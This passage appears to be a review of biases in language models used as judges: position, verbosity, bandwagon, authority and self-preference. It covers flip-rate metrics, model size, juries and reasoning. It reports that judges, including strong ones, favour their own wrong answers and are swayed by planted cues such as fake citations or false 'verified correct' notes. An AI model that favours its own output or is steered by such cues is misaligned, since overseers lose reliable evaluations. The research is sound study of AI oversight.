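# Model size, reasoning, chain of thought and in-context examples in language models used as judges and critics: effects on accuracy and bias

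## What a judge model does and how its bias is measured

A judge model compares or scores the outputs of other models, and its decision is called a verdict. A critic model looks for errors in an output and describes them, for example by pointing to the line of a program that will crash. Both stand in for human readers, mostly because human readers are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid their human experts about a dollar per question in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which gave the method its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used five language models of 2026 as judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, at a cost of between 31 cents and $7.28 per thousand verdicts.

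Judges' verdicts are used in benchmarks and leaderboards, as rewards for training new models, and in systems that generate several answers and keep the best one, as Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe in *JudgeBench*. Judges and critics also review other models' work. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), for example, the judge reads an answer together with the reasoning that led to it. The same bias can have different effects depending on how the verdicts are used. If a leaderboard shuffles the order of the answers, a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first can average out over many comparisons. But a model in training can learn to produce whatever its judge overrates, so training with a judge that overrates length may produce long-winded models.

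In pairwise comparison, a judge model sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. In pointwise scoring, it sees one answer and gives it a number, for instance on the 1–10 scale in the prompt reproduced in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026). Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ranking 6 models takes 15 comparisons, and ranking 60 takes 1,770. Pointwise scoring avoids this problem, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may drift if the judge model changes.

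The formats can also give conflicting results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times in each format. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, yet the same judges kept picking winners in pairwise comparison. A pairwise verdict therefore gives little information about how much better the winning answer was.

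### Four ways to change a judge

One way to try to improve a judge is to use a larger model, meaning one with more parameters. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used Qwen3 models ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Companies often keep the sizes of their commercial models secret, so "larger" sometimes means only newer or more expensive.

A second option is a reasoning-tuned model, which has learned to write long reasoning before it answers, usually through reinforcement learning or by imitating another such model. To isolate the effect of that training, researchers compare a reasoning-tuned model with an ordinary one from the same base or series. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Llama 3.3 70B with a version of it that learned from R1. Some models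 have a thinking mode that turns long reasoning on or off, which allows an even cleaner comparison. Some have a reasoning effort setting or token budget that controls how long they reason.

The remaining two methods change only the prompt, not the model's weights. With chain of thought, the prompt tells the model to write out its reasoning before the verdict, which an ordinary model can also do. With in-context examples, the prompt includes a few solved judging cases. Zheng and colleagues used three: one where the first answer was better, one where the second was better, and one tie.

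### The biases

A judge model is biased when something that should not matter shifts its verdict. For example, if it compares the answers "29" and "28" to the question "How many days did February 2024 have?", its verdict should depend only on the fact that "29" is right.

| Bias | The judge favours an answer because | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | of where it stands in the prompt | "28" wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second |
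| Verbosity bias | it is longer | "28" wins once it carries a paragraph on the Roman calendar |
| Bandwagon bias | a majority is said to prefer it | "28" wins once the prompt adds that 90% of people chose it |
| Authority bias | an expert or a citation is attached to it | "28" wins once it cites an invented almanac |
| Self-preference | the judge wrote it | "28" wins because it is the judge's own answer |

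Self-preference is harmful only when, as here, the other answer is objectively better. A judge should pick its own answer if that answer is right. Similarly, favoring longer answers or answers with citations is a bias only when the extra length or the citation adds nothing, since longer answers are often better and a real source is evidence. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects twelve such effects in a test suite called CALM. It also covers the effects of an emotional tone, irrelevant remarks about an answer's author, and the name of a famous model.

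Zheng and colleagues made the first widely cited measurements in 2023. To measure position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders for 23.8% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and GPT-4 for 65.0%. All three tended to favour the answer shown first. Renaming the assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2%, so part of its preference was for the label "Assistant A" rather than for the first position.

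"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested verbosity bias on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list, and the rephrased copy was placed before the original, so the longer answer made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in 2. GPT-4 was the strongest judge at the time and also the most consistent, which started the hope that biases would disappear as models improved.

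### Accuracy, flip rate and robustness rate

Let $y_i$ be the answer that the judge picks for pair $i$, and $y_i^*$ the answer that really is better. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i = y_i^*],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 if not.

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires benchmarks of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. *RewardBench* (2024) gives a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt, in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. It has 2,985 prompts, according to the subset sizes in *RM-R1* (2025). JudgeBench, from Tan and colleagues, has 350 pairs of one correct and one subtly wrong answer to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so their style is similar. LLMBar, from Zeng,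 Yu and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, has 419 pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. In 319 of them, the bad answer tends to be more polished. EvalBiasBench, from Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) in *OffsetBias*, has 80 handmade pairs in which the wrong answer has one of six features that could mislead a judge, such as length or specific-sounding detail.

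Bias itself needs no known right answer, because the test compares the judge with itself. One design swaps the two answers and asks again. If $y_i^{\text{swap}}$ is the answer picked after the swap,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i^{\text{swap}} \neq y_i].$$

A judge flips if it chooses a different text when the two answers swap places, so a judge that says "the first one" both times has flipped. Others use the term differently. Yagubyan's "flip rate" is the share of repeated verdicts that go against the majority, and in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) it is the share of decisions that change when the text contains noise.

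The other design injects a cue, such as padding, a fake citation or a sentence about what most people prefer, and asks again. If $y_i^{\text{cue}}$ is the new pick,

$$\text{robustness rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i^{\text{cue}} = y_i].$$

Ye and colleagues also treat the swap as a cue, and then the robustness rate is one minus the flip rate.

A judge's measured accuracy depends on how its verdicts are scored. Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and mark the pair as wrong if the two verdicts contradict each other. Under that rule, a judge that picks at random scores 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. Averaging accuracy over the two orders would give both judges 50%. The handling of ties also affects the score, so *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) reports accuracy both with ties counted as wrong and with ties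 counted as half right.

A more consistent judge is not always more accurate. Zeng and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4 on LLMBar. With the most accurate prompt, GPT-4 reached 85.4% accuracy and chose the same answer after the order was swapped in 89.8% of cases. With another prompt, which had GPT-4 reconcile its own contradictory verdicts, consistency rose to 97.5% but accuracy was 83.0%.

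The robustness rate is also incomplete, because it does not show whether a changed verdict became right or wrong. When Wang and colleagues attached fake authorities to the worse answers in a set of preference pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.80. The robustness rate was 0.86, so 14% of verdicts changed, and accuracy could rise by 14 points only if practically every change was from wrong to right. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation may prompt the model to check more carefully.

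Lukassen and colleagues raise the possibility that some judges simply mark down answers with citations. They tested this on typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer instead of text. Adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised the median model's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.81, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 0.41. Such a judge would look robust, or even improved, if a test added the citation only to the worse answer, so a sound test has to add it to each answer in turn.

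### Why fewer flips need not mean less bias

Let $m$ be how much better a judge rates answer A than answer B, and suppose the answer shown first gets a fixed bonus $b$. When A is first, the judge prefers A if $m + b > 0$. When B is first, B gets the bonus, so the judge prefers A only if $m - b > 0$. A therefore wins in both orders if $m > b$, and B wins in both if $m < -b$. If $|m| < b$, whichever answer is first wins, so the verdict flips when the order is swapped.

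Three hypothetical judges compare the same ten pairs, and A is better in every pair. The plain judge estimates the gaps as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The sharper judge estimates every gap as twice as wide. The fairer judge makes the same estimates as the plain judge but gives half the bonus.

| Judge | Perceived gaps | Bonus $b$ | Pairs that flip | Accuracy over both orders |
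|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | as listed | 1 | 5 of 10 | 75% |
| Sharper | doubled | 1 | 2 of 10 | 90% |
| Fairer | as listed | 0.5 | 2 of 10 | 90% |

The sharper judge flips less than half as often as the plain one, although its bonus is the same. It discriminates better, so fewer pairs are close enough for the bias to change the verdict. The flip rate depends only on the size of $m$ relative to $b$, so nobody could tell the sharper judge from the fairer one on these ten pairs. Accuracy also rises as flips fall. A flipped pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so each flip lowers accuracy by half a point, whatever caused it. Accuracy and flip rate should therefore be strongly correlated across judges even if $b$ never changes.

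Even if the sharper judge and the fairer judge give the same verdicts on one task, the difference between them matters when the task changes. For example, they might compare ten pairs of competent poems, where extra ability does not help and the sharper judge perceives no wider gaps than the plain one. If the gaps are again those listed above, the sharper judge's flips go back to 5 of 10, while the fairer judge's stay at 2. The same thing happens if the answers themselves get closer in quality, which is likely when the models being compared are all good.

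Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged more consistently when the models it compared were further apart in quality. With the same prompt, it was consistent in 67.5% of cases when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, 73.8% with the weaker Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied by subject, from 36% in the humanities and 42% in writing to 86% in mathematics and coding. They add that the confident verdicts on mathematics and coding were often wrong, so a large perceived gap in quality may not be real. Ye and colleagues likewise found more bias in pairs from preference data than in pairs on factual questions, and suggest that this is because the preference pairs differ less in quality.

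*DIAL* (2026) traces order effects in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. With enough swapped pairs, one can estimate the size and direction of each judge's position effect, as *BayesJudge* (2026) does for judges of summaries. The estimated effect was near zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while Claude-Haiku-4.5 showed a strong preference for the second position, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues saw in the judges of 2023.

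### Chance, and why a test needs a control

So far the judge has been a fixed rule. Real judges usually sample their text at random, and the same prompt can bring a different verdict the next time. Suppose a judge picks its favoured answer with probability $p$ on every call. Two calls agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

For $p = 0.9$ this is 0.82. If a cue with no effect is added, the robustness rate will still be 0.82, and a careless reader will conclude that the cue changed 18% of the verdicts. Averaging over several runs does not help, because it only estimates the same misleading number more precisely.

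The remedy is to send some prompts again with no cue at all. The share of verdicts that stay the same is the consistency rate, which Ye and colleagues report next to the robustness rate. Lukassen and colleagues subtract one from the other:

$$\text{excess} = \text{consistency rate} - \text{robustness rate}.$$

The excess is the share of verdicts that the cue changes beyond the share that change on repetition alone. It can slightly understate the bias of an inconsistent judge, because a random change sometimes cancels one caused by the cue. Correcting for inconsistency can reverse a ranking. A judge with a consistency rate of 1.00 and a robustness rate of 0.90 has an excess of 10 percentage points. A judge with a consistency rate of 0.82 and a robustness rate of 0.80 is less robust but has an excess of only 2 points.

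In the results of Ye and colleagues, swapping the answers changed 18.2% of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, but sending the same prompt twice changed 14.4%, so position accounts for less than 4 percentage points. ChatGPT changed 43.4% of its verdicts after a swap and 9.4% on repetition, so the 34-point difference is a real position effect. Lukassen and colleagues found that the median typed decision model looked more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests by the robustness rate, but in only three by the excess.

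Judges are less consistent on some pairs of answers than on others. In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6% of the 50 verdicts on a pair went against the majority. A judge gave the same verdict every time on roughly a third of the pairs, but on 28% of them, more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so these figures mix sampling noise with position bias. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the sampling, to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

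With the control in place, position bias looks much smaller than it did in 2023, at least in some recent judges. Lukassen and colleagues put the excess at no more than 6 verdicts in 100 for their five 2026 judges, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Yet *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports flip rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, on 1,200 pairs of summaries with ties not allowed. The results do not necessarily conflict, because the second set comes from older models, consists of raw flip rates, and is based on pairs of summaries of the same text, which may often be close in quality. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how close the answers were and how often the judge contradicts itself regardless of order.

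## Whether larger judges are less biased

Very small judges are more biased than large ones, at least by position and length. It is less clear whether size keeps helping beyond a few billion parameters, or whether larger judges are fairer or just better at telling answers apart. Yang and colleagues audited eight judges in July 2026. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the other four were successive releases of a commercial model, MiniMax M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B had a flip rate of 0.320, against 0.117 to 0.147 for the MiniMax models. Verbosity bias, measured by adding a fixed string of harmless padding, fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957.

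That correlation is between flip rate and accuracy, not flip rate and size. Only the four Qwen3 models are a series of different sizes from one family. Going from Qwen3-1.7B to a MiniMax model also changes the maker, the training data and the training method, and Yang and colleagues say that the MiniMax releases are not a controlled experiment. Consecutive MiniMax releases differ in accuracy by at most 0.022, so together they count for little more than one data point. The newest, M2.7, has the highest flip rate of these releases (14.7%). Accuracy and flip rate would still be strongly correlated if every judge had the same position bonus, as the plain and sharper judges do in the ten-pair example.

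LLMBar may also overstate the benefit of size. Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar rose by more than 20 points between 1.7B and 32B, but it did not rise on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons. The audit measured flips only on LLMBar, so it does not show whether larger models flip less on other tasks.

Even for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, position bias is a smaller problem than consistently choosing the wrong answer. Its accuracy on LLMBar was 0.463. If that figure is about the same in both orders, the model chose the right answer in both orders on about 30% of pairs, chose the wrong answer in both on about 38%, and changed its choice with the order on 32%. LLMBar's polished wrong answers probably explain many of the consistent errors.

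### One model family at several sizes

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared judges of different sizes from a single model family. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of answers that people have compared and gives the worse answer an unfair advantage. For example, a language model rewrites the worse answer in a confident tone and removes confident wording from the better one. The benchmark has 4,504 pairs covering twelve biases. Two annotators checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97.

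Their measure is the bias sensitivity rate. With $y_i$, $y_i^{\text{cue}}$ and $y_i^*$ again standing for the first pick, the pick after the cue and the better answer,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i = y_i^* \text{ and } y_i^{\text{cue}} \neq y_i^*]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i = y_i^*]}.$$

If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and adding the cue makes 16 of those 80 verdicts wrong, its sensitivity is 20%. Counting only verdicts that were right without the cue helps separate bias from ignorance, since a judge that cannot do the arithmetic is usually wrong before the cue is added. The measure does not control for randomness, so a judge that picks at random between the two answers has a sensitivity of 50% even though it has no bias.

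Subtracting the verdicts that the cues changed from wrong to right gives a rough correction. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a net loss of 969 correct verdicts, or 22% of the total. Claude-3.7-Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of 93, or 2%. Its sensitivity of 10.2% therefore overstates how much the cues reduced its accuracy.

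To test the effect of size, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B as two kinds of judge. One kind writes out reasoning and a verdict, and the other only outputs a score for each answer. Accuracy rose with size for both. Sensitivity fell noticeably with size in the judges that write verdicts, but stayed low and roughly flat in the score-only judges. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because training rewards score-only judges for scoring the better answer above the worse one, which may direct even a small model to differences in quality.

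There are at least two other possible explanations. All of these judges had already been trained against bias, which at 7B had cut the score-only judge's sensitivity from 30.4% to 12.2%, so there may have been little bias left for greater size to remove. Zhou and colleagues also tested the two kinds of judge on different sets of biases. A score-only judge reads one answer at a time, so it cannot prefer whichever comes first, and they left out position bias, bandwagon bias and one other bias for these judges. If size mainly reduces those three, the benefit would appear only in the judges that write verdicts.

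Judges of the same size and nearly the same accuracy can still differ in bias. Zhou and colleagues also tested two score-only judges by other developers, both made from Llama 3.1 8B. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 was right on 83.1% of the original pairs and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on 83.0%, but their sensitivities were 23.3% and 11.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute Skywork's lower sensitivity to its larger and better filtered training data.

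### Wider gaps or a smaller bonus

A larger judge could flip its verdicts less often because it rates the answers further apart in quality, like the sharper judge in the ten-pair example, or because it gives a smaller bonus for position, like the fairer judge. If only the quality gaps widen, the larger judge should flip less often on tasks where it distinguishes better between answers, and just as often elsewhere.

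*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) provides data for a test because it covers typed decision models, which several makers offer in more than one size. The accuracies below are computed from probabilities averaged over both orders. This largely cancels the position bonus, so they measure fairly cleanly how well each judge discriminates.

| Decision model | Size | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench flip rate |
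|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 0.8B | 54.0% | 68.0% |
| Kev | 4B | 66.6% | 38.6% |
| Kev | 9B | 69.1% | 38.3% |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 4.5B | 70.0% | 23.1% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 27B | 81.1% | 7.7% |
| Clef-flash | 9B | 68.0% | 26.9% |
| Clef | 27B | 76.0% | 21.1% |
| DReX v1.5 | 9B | 69.1% | 18.0% |
| DReX v2.0 | 35B | 77.4% | 28.9% |

Subramanian's claim that Kev's flip rate does not fall as the model grows holds only from 4B to 9B. The 0.8B model is far worse, picking whichever answer was in its preferred position on 68% of pairs. Accuracy also barely rises from 4B to 9B, so the flat flip rate is expected if size works by widening gaps. Kev-4B flips on only 15.5% to 19.8% of pairs in three other benchmarks, half as often as on JudgeBench, where the answers are hard to tell apart. Since the judge is the same, the difference presumably comes from the pairs.

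The two Perplexity models, pplx-flash and pplx-decider, fit the same pattern. On JudgeBench, the larger model is 11 points more accurate and flips a third as often. On RM-Bench, where some answers are more elaborate than others, it is only 3 points more accurate and only slightly less biased. The smaller model's accuracy is 28.9 points lower when the worse answer is the more elaborate one than when the better answer is. For the larger model, the gap is 23.3 points.

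DReX does not fit this pattern. Version 2.0 is larger and discriminates better than version 1.5, yet it flips more, so its position bonus must have grown. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time, and its training may also differ in other ways. Training clearly matters, because pplx-flash and Kev-4B are about the same size and come from the same base family, but their flip rates are 23.1% and 38.6%. Among ordinary language models, too, larger judges are not always less biased. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the judge with the highest flip rate, DeepSeek-V3.1, is several times larger than the one with the lowest, GPT-OSS-120b.

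The best test would give judges of every size the same pairs of nearly equal answers, because greater ability cannot much widen the gap a judge sees between them. The closest experiment is from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues used pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 was still more consistent than GPT-3.5 when the order of the answers was swapped, which hints that it gives a smaller bonus for position. But the judges could also call a tie, and a judge that called a tie in both orders counted as consistent even though it chose neither answer.

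### Biases that size does not fix

Larger judges compare best with smaller ones on position bias. In 2024 Ye and colleagues ran their CALM tests on six models, and the stronger models did not do best on every test. When the researchers rewrote answers in an emotional tone, ChatGPT, the oldest of the six, gave the same verdict as before 80.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for GPT-4-Turbo and 66.0% for Claude-3.5. Randomness does not explain these changes, because all three gave the same verdict at least 99% of the time when they judged an unchanged pair twice.

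The control makes more difference for bandwagon bias. ChatGPT kept 68.8% of its verdicts after reading that a majority preferred one answer, and GPT-4-Turbo kept 63.8%, but GPT-4-Turbo was also less consistent on repetition. Compared with repetition alone, the majority claim raised the share of changed verdicts by about 22 percentage points for both models, about 31 for Claude-3.5 and about 13 for GPT-4o. These results show that a generally stronger judge can be more easily swayed by a particular cue, although the four models are not a series of increasing sizes.

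Tone still affects newer judges. Subramanian repeated part of CALM on judges from 2026, using emotional rewrites of the better answer. When the tone was angry, the inexpensive Claude Haiku 5.5 kept 31% of its verdicts, while GPT-5.6 without reasoning and Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking each kept 9%. When the tone was sad, Opus kept the most, at 42%. Two models checked whether the rewrites had the same substance as the originals, and counting only the rewrites that passed both checks changed the results by a few points at most.

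Close calls don't easily explain this. The same judges were right on 85% to 89% of the pairs before the rewrite, so they could usually tell which answer was better, but the tone outweighed that difference. An angry answer to a homework question might really be worse, though. The judges' instructions put correctness first but also listed helpfulness as a criterion. If tone is a legitimate part of quality, a strong judge should react to it, and the test measures something other than bias.

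Some cues even mislead larger judges more often than smaller ones. Subramanian appended a note to the wrong answer saying that it had been checked against the reference solution and was correct. In pairwise comparison, the note reversed 23% of Kev-0.8B's correct verdicts, 32% of Kev-4B's and 36% of Kev-9B's. Perhaps the smallest model often failed to process the note. When the judges instead answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each answer separately, reversals fell with model size, from 42% to 24% to 16%. So even for one cue and one family of models, the effect of size can depend on the judging format.

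### Why more judges do not cancel a shared bias

If one large judge is still biased, a jury of several judges may seem like a remedy. Three independent votes, each right with probability $p$, give a correct majority with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

For $p = 0.8$ this is 0.896, a gain of almost 10 points. The gain depends on the votes being wrong on different pairs. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same pair, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Yang and colleagues model this correlation by letting $p$ vary from pair to pair according to a beta distribution, with a wider spread for a higher $\rho$. In that model, with an average $p$ of 0.8 and $\rho = 0.7$, the majority of three votes is right only 80.5% of the time.

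Real juries are about that bad or worse. When Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times on LLMBar, $\rho$ was between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax models and between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3. With Qwen3-1.7B, one, three and five votes gave accuracies of 0.463, 0.475 and 0.482, a total gain of about eight pairs out of 419. This judge is a poor candidate for a jury because it is wrong more often than right, and independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to 0.445 with three votes and 0.431 with five. Across all the single-model juries on LLMBar, the formula for independent votes missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 for the version with correlated errors.

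Each vote reflects the perceived gap, the bonus and some random noise. Adding votes averages out only the noise, because the votes share the bias. Suppose that a judge picks the longer of two answers 70% of the time although the shorter one is better. A majority of three such votes picks the longer answer 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. The majority is therefore more consistent than a single judge but also more biased. Swapping the order of the answers for half of the votes corrects position bias but not length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position.

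Mixing different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and strong models seem to make increasingly similar ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the answers of 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Raw agreement would be misleading, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

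$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the two models give each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two models that choose different wrong options count as disagreeing. A value of 0 means the models overlap no more than expected by chance.

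Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. If the trend continues, a second strong judge will correct fewer of the first one's errors than its accuracy suggests.

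Similarity between models also affects single judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others as right or wrong, without a reference solution. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy, so a judge's preference for its own answers extends to those of similar models. The bias was mostly weaker in larger judges. The correlation between marks and similarity fell from 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B, and from 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.45 for the 70B version, but it was 0.65 for both the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2.

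The finding about overlapping mistakes comes from exam questions and models from early 2025 or earlier, so it is only indirect evidence about 2026 judges. Yang and colleagues directly tested juries of different models voting on the same pairs under the same prompt. These juries were also less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors were independent.

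## Whether stronger models favour their own answers

Stronger models write better answers, so even as fair judges they should pick their own answers more often. To tell merit from bias, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, and the Python tasks in MBPP+, which come with tests.

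Eleven models acted as judges: five Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 72B, four Llama 3 models from 3B to 70B, and Gemma 2 at 9B and 27B. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. If the opponents had varied, a judge with weaker ones would have appeared to favour its own answers more. The prompt did not say which model wrote each answer, and the judge could call a tie. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. If one verdict was a tie, the other counted, and if the two verdicts picked different answers, the result was a tie.

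### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

For one judge and one opponent, let $D$ be all the questions and $S$ those on which the judge picks its own answer. Let $R$ be the questions on which only the judge's answer is right, and $W$ those on which only the opponent's answer is right. Then

$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{|S|}{|D|},$$

$$\text{legitimate share} = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|S \cap (R \cup W)|},$$

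$$\text{harmful propensity} = \frac{|S \cap W|}{|W|}.$$

The legitimate share is how often the judge's own answer was right when the judge chose it. The harmful propensity is how often the judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong. Both figures are averages over the seven opponents.

Models that answered more accurately also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. Better models also picked their own answers more often, and were usually right to do so. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 55% of all comparisons. When exactly one of the two answers was right and it picked its own, that choice was correct about 97% of the time. But when only the opponent was right, it still picked its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500, 73.5% on MMLU and 62.7% on MBPP+.

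The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 probably rests on few cases, because a 72B model rarely fails a mathematics problem that a 1B model solves. It is an unweighted average of 100% against five opponents, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. The trend with size also depends on the model family. On MATH500, the harmful propensity of the Qwen2.5 models was between 57% and 60% from 3B to 14B, then 71% at 32B and 86% at 72B, while both 70B Llama models were below 40%. On MMLU, it rose with size in both families, and the Llama models went from 30% at 3B to 73% for Llama-3.3-70B.

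The harmful propensity measure also seems to leave out ties. Qwen2.5-3B picked itself in only 6 of its 500 comparisons with GPT-4o on MATH500 (1.2%), too few to produce its harmful propensity of 36.3% against GPT-4o. If so, a judge that picks at random would score 50%, and Qwen2.5-3B's average of 57.5% is not far from guessing.

Chen and colleagues interpret the high figures for strong models as overconfidence. A simpler explanation may be that a model can repeat its misunderstanding of a problem when judging, so that its own wrong answer looks right. This could happen even if the judge does not recognise its own text. A strong model's remaining mistakes are mostly on hard problems, where rechecking is least likely to help.

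### How harm can fall while the propensity rises

Suppose that a weak and a strong judge each compare their answers to 1,000 questions with those of one opponent, which gets 500 right.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge answers correctly | 300 | 850 |
| Only the judge's answer is right | 100 | 400 |
| Of these, the judge picks its own answer | 60 | 380 |
| Only the opponent's answer is right | 300 | 50 |
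| Of these, the judge picks its own answer | 150 | 40 |
| Legitimate share | 29% | 90% |
| Harmful propensity | 50% | 80% |

The strong judge is more likely to stand by a mistake, but it makes so few that it gives itself 40 undeserved wins, compared with 150 for the weaker judge. The total matters most for a leaderboard, so the strong judge is clearly preferable there. Its tendency to stand by its mistakes matters more if the comparison is meant to catch the strong model's errors, because it would reject four out of five corrections.

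### Reasoning before the verdict

In the experiments so far, the judges output only a label. Chen and colleagues also had five of the judges write a chain of thought first. In a third condition, they used Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 through distillation. The table gives the harmful propensity, in per cent, for no reasoning, chain of thought and long reasoning, in that order.

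| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 29.5, 22.8, 15.3 | 48.1, 41.2, 40.2 | 65.4, 21.1, 12.9 |
| Llama 70B | 34.3, 21.2, 17.6 | 73.4, 68.5, 61.9 | 44.1, 34.8, 8.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.9, 19.3, 17.0 | 63.6, 40.4, 33.1 | 47.7, 32.7, 15.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 59.5, 27.0, 24.0 | 68.4, 63.3, 53.1 | 53.6, 41.5, 12.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 71.0, 56.2, 34.6 | 76.0, 57.1, 55.9 | 50.2, 30.1, 5.4 |

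The harmful propensity falls at every step in all 15 cases. On average, it falls from 50% to 29% to 22% on MATH500, from 66% to 54% to 49% on MMLU, and from 52% to 32% to 11% on MBPP+. Ordinary chain of thought accounts for most of the drop on MATH500 and MMLU and about half of it on MBPP+. On MATH500, it also used far fewer tokens than long reasoning, averaging between 97 and 237 per verdict compared with 796 to 1,473.

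Only the first step compares a model with itself. The long-reasoning judges have different weights and ran at a higher sampling temperature. They also judged their own answers, not those of the models they were distilled from, so the mistakes they could favour were different. The extra drop may come from longer reasoning, the distillation or the change in mistakes. A tie does not count as a judge choosing its own answer, so some of the drop in either step could come from judges calling more ties without finding the right answer more often.

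### Comparing the judge with other judges

Most judging involves tasks with no answer key. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare the judge with three "gold" judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. If $w_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answers win by its own verdicts, and $w_{\text{gold}}$ the share they win according to the gold judges, then

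$$\text{DBG score} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{gold}}.$$

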